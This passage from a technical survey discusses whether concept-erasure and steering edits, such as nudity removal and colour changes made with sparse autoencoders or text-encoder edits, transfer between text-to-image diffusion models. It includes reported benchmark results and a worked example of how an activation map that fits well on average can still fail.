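Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report better measurements in *D-Scope*, although their edits concern colours and materials rather than safety. They trained sparse autoencoders on SANA-Sprint, a transformer that generates an image in one step, and reused them on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. In a typical task, they turn a dress red by adding one direction from an autoencoder's dictionary to the activations inside the dress's outline. They then use an image–text encoder to measure how much more closely the region matches the description "red dress".

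For reference, the researchers built a direction for each case by comparing the model's activations for the original prompt with those for a prompt that asks for the change. Averaged over 15 dictionaries, a single feature achieved 79% of the reference's gain on SANA-Sprint and 82% on SANA. Relative to the reference, the features were therefore about as effective in a model that was not used to train them.

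This is good evidence that directions can still work after distillation. But the researchers picked the best strength for each image after seeing the scores, which inflates the results for the features in both models. They also trained no dictionaries on SANA itself, so we don't know how much performance is lost by reusing the old ones.

### Models that share a text encoder

Many text-to-image models use the same CLIP encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. An edit inside that encoder needs no translation, because one can swap the edited encoder into another model that uses it.

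Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested this with a method they call HiRM. They change only the first block of the encoder, where earlier work had located information about visual attributes, but they set the goal at the last block, where the meaning of the whole prompt comes together. For prompts about the unwanted concept, training minimises

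average over t of ‖hₜ − c · rₜ‖²

where hₜ is the last block's output for the t-th piece of the prompt, rₜ is a random direction and c sets its length. The concept's name then leads to a meaningless vector.

They moved the edited encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Flux, a much larger transformer, without further training. They did the same with an encoder edited by Diff-QuickFix, an earlier method that changes a single matrix in the first block. The table gives the percentage of images that contained nudity. The prompts in the last two rows come from adversarial test sets.

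| Prompts | SD 1.4 | with HiRM | with Diff-QuickFix | Flux | with HiRM | with Diff-QuickFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 95.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 88.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9 | 8.0 | 21.2 | 25.4 | 9.7 | 12.2 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that HiRM roughly halves nudity in Flux on adversarial prompts without making images match ordinary prompts less closely. On I2P prompts, HiRM reduces nudity by 95% in the original model but only 28% in Flux, where Diff-QuickFix has almost no effect. This is probably because Flux also encodes the prompt with T5, a second encoder that neither method changes.

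*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) argues that removing a concept from the text embedding is enough to keep it out of the image in models with a U-Net, where most erasure methods already act on the text information. The Flux results suggest that this is true only if all the text passes through the edited encoder. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that edits confined to the text encoder can be weaker against adversarial prompts.

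A transferred encoder may work best as a second layer of protection. EraseAnything, an erasure method built for Flux, left nudity in 29.5% of images on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, and adding the HiRM encoder lowered this to 3.2%. But the edit transfers easily because both models contain the same CLIP encoder. It relies on knowledge about CLIP, so its success doesn't show whether two denoisers represent nudity alike.

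### Carrying a direction to a different architecture

An edit inside the denoiser is harder to move. An adapter made for one layer can't attach to a layer of a different width, and Lee and colleagues point out that Flux lacks the separate cross-attention layers that most U-Net methods edit. *SPEED* (2025) reports erasure in Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, as evidence that its method transfers, but the researchers adapted the method to the new architecture instead of moving a finished edit.

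Moving the edit itself would require a map between the two models' activations. To build one, a researcher could run the same images through both models at matching noise levels and record the activations aᵢ in the source and bᵢ in the target. Images are a better choice than prompts, because two models draw different pictures from the same prompt. Ridge regression then finds the matrix M that minimises

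sum over i of ‖M aᵢ − bᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

where the second term discourages large entries. If d is the direction for nudity in the source, M d is the candidate direction in the target.

The candidate direction also needs rescaling, because activations in one model can be many times larger than in another. A rule from Xu and colleagues would suit this. They scale the direction to length 1, then multiply it by the typical length of the model's activations at the current denoising step and by a chosen strength, such as 0.15.

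Finally, the edit should be tested on prompts that were not used in the fit. It should remove the concept and leave everything else unchanged. The mapped direction should also do much better than a random direction of the same length, and about as well as a direction found in the target model itself. If it does much worse than the target's own direction, the map has lost something important.

None of these erasure and steering studies transfers a direction from one architecture to another in this way. Badrinath and colleagues suggested that unsafe regions map linearly between latent spaces, but they didn't transfer an edit either.

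### A map that is accurate on average

An invented example shows why a good fit isn't enough. Suppose both models represent each image with the same three numbers, for daylight, metal and the shape of a gun. The correct map would then leave every vector unchanged. Guns are made of metal, so the source model's direction for guns is d = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

The researcher fits M on 1,000 photographs, none of which shows a gun. The third number is zero in all of them, so ridge regression ignores it:

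M(x, y, z) ≈ (x, y, 0)

Suppose we test the map on 1,000 new photographs, whose vectors have an average squared length of 100. One photograph shows a gun and has the vector (0, 3, 4), but the map predicts (0, 3, 0), a squared error of 16. The other 999 predictions are almost perfect, so the total squared error is about 16 out of 100,000, and the map explains 99.98% of the squared activation.

The safety edit fails anyway. The mapped direction is M d = (0, 0.6, 0), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0, 1, 0), the direction for metal. Removing this direction from the photograph of the gun leaves (0, 0, 4), which still has 3.2 of its original 5 units along d. The edit also removes the entire metal component from a photograph of a saucepan at (0, 3, 0). Rescaling made this damage worse because it corrected the direction's length but not where it points.

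Real diffusion models are vulnerable to this because a few directions account for most of their activity. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that most of the variance in Flux's activations lies in the first few dozen directions. When they did not correct for this, their sparse autoencoders could explain over 60% of the variance even though more than 99% of the features were never active. Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme case, in which an autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance using 1.5% of its features.

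For autoencoders, rescaling the activations so that every direction varies equally lowered the share of unused features in Flux to under 30%. The same step should help when fitting a map, but it can't supply information missing from the data, so the fitting set also has to contain many varied examples of the unsafe concept. The researcher should report the error on those examples separately.

### A network that is not a diffusion model

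These erasure studies don't test their edits in a classifier or an image encoder either. It is less clear what an edit should achieve there, because a classifier produces no images to remove a concept from. Erasing a concept would mean that the classifier's decision no longer depends on it. That would be useful for a shortcut, such as staining that reveals which hospital an image came from, but harmful in a content filter, which has to recognise nudity to block it. A filter would need to use the mapped direction to detect the concept.

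A non-diffusion network has also helped with detection across several diffusion models at once. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 concepts on DINOv2 and used it to compare real photographs with pictures that four diffusion models generated from the same captions. Some concepts, such as bird feeders, were much rarer in the generated pictures. Such a dictionary needs only the finished images, so researchers could use it to check whether an erased concept is gone from a generator of any architecture. It would not remove the concept, and the knowledge would come from DINOv2 rather than from a diffusion model.

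### Repeating the method on each model

Instead of moving an edit, one can train a new dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, on each model and find the features again. Sparse autoencoders have proved fairly adaptable to different models. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) adapted them to PixArt, a diffusion transformer, by adding a small network that rescales and shifts the activations according to the timestep. They used the resulting features to remove an architectural style and make a person look older.

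The same design also ran on SDXL, a large U-Net, and on Flux. Inserting the dictionary raised the FID by only 0.14 on SDXL and 0.04 on Flux. The match between prompts and images fell on all six measures in both models, though Huang and colleagues describe it as close to the original. On Flux, for example, the score for giving objects the right colours dropped from 0.61 to 0.55. Starting again also takes a lot of computing, since each training run took 40 hours on eight graphics cards.

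D-Scope repeated the method more systematically, with 150 autoencoders on two transformers. On the second, Nitro-1-PixArt, a single feature achieved 69% of the reference direction's gain, less than on SANA-Sprint.

Adding a concept seems easier than removing one, which is a problem for safety. Shabalin and colleagues could steer Flux with a feature only if the prompt already suggested it. For example, an anime feature changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Negative steering removed only small details. Cassano and colleagues tested an autoencoder edit on SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, and it erased the object in only 14% of images. Their replacement method did no better, so neither was an effective safeguard on that model.

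The method also runs on networks that don't generate images. Olson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their sparse features for CLIP, and it reached 81.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.7% for the original activations. For DINOv2, the sparse features raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects from 75.2% to 66.3%.

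### When simpler methods do better

A method that works on many models is worth applying to another only if it does better than what that model's users already have. Olson and colleagues' sparse features did worse than the original activations of ResNet, a classifier, on ImageNet and on all four sets of unfamiliar images. They suspect that ResNet's representation is too specialised because the model learned only from ImageNet.

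The reference direction in D-Scope is a simple baseline for steering, computed by subtracting the activations of two generated images. It beat the best sparse feature on all three models, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the subtraction requires the model to generate the desired image first, while D-Scope needs only a text description. Rewriting the prompt was even simpler and matched the description about as well as the subtraction or better, but it changed much more of the rest of the picture.

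In Cassano and colleagues' comparison of methods for erasing objects, SalUn averaged 94.3% over the benchmark's three measures, and SAeUron averaged 82.3%. *SAEmnesia*, which uses labels to tie each concept to one feature, averaged 91.5%. The best result, 95.3%, came from combining a similar autoencoder with the team's own replacement method, which uses the features to find the object but not to change it.

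For erasing nudity, it is less clear which method is better. Huang and colleagues report that nudity remains in 0.64% of images on I2P with TIDE and 0.80% with RECE, a simpler method that edits the cross-attention weights with a formula. RECE seems to offer the better tradeoff in their results, since it raised the FID by 0.6 and TIDE raised it by 3.3. But in Lee and colleagues' tests, RECE damaged ordinary images more than any other method they compared.
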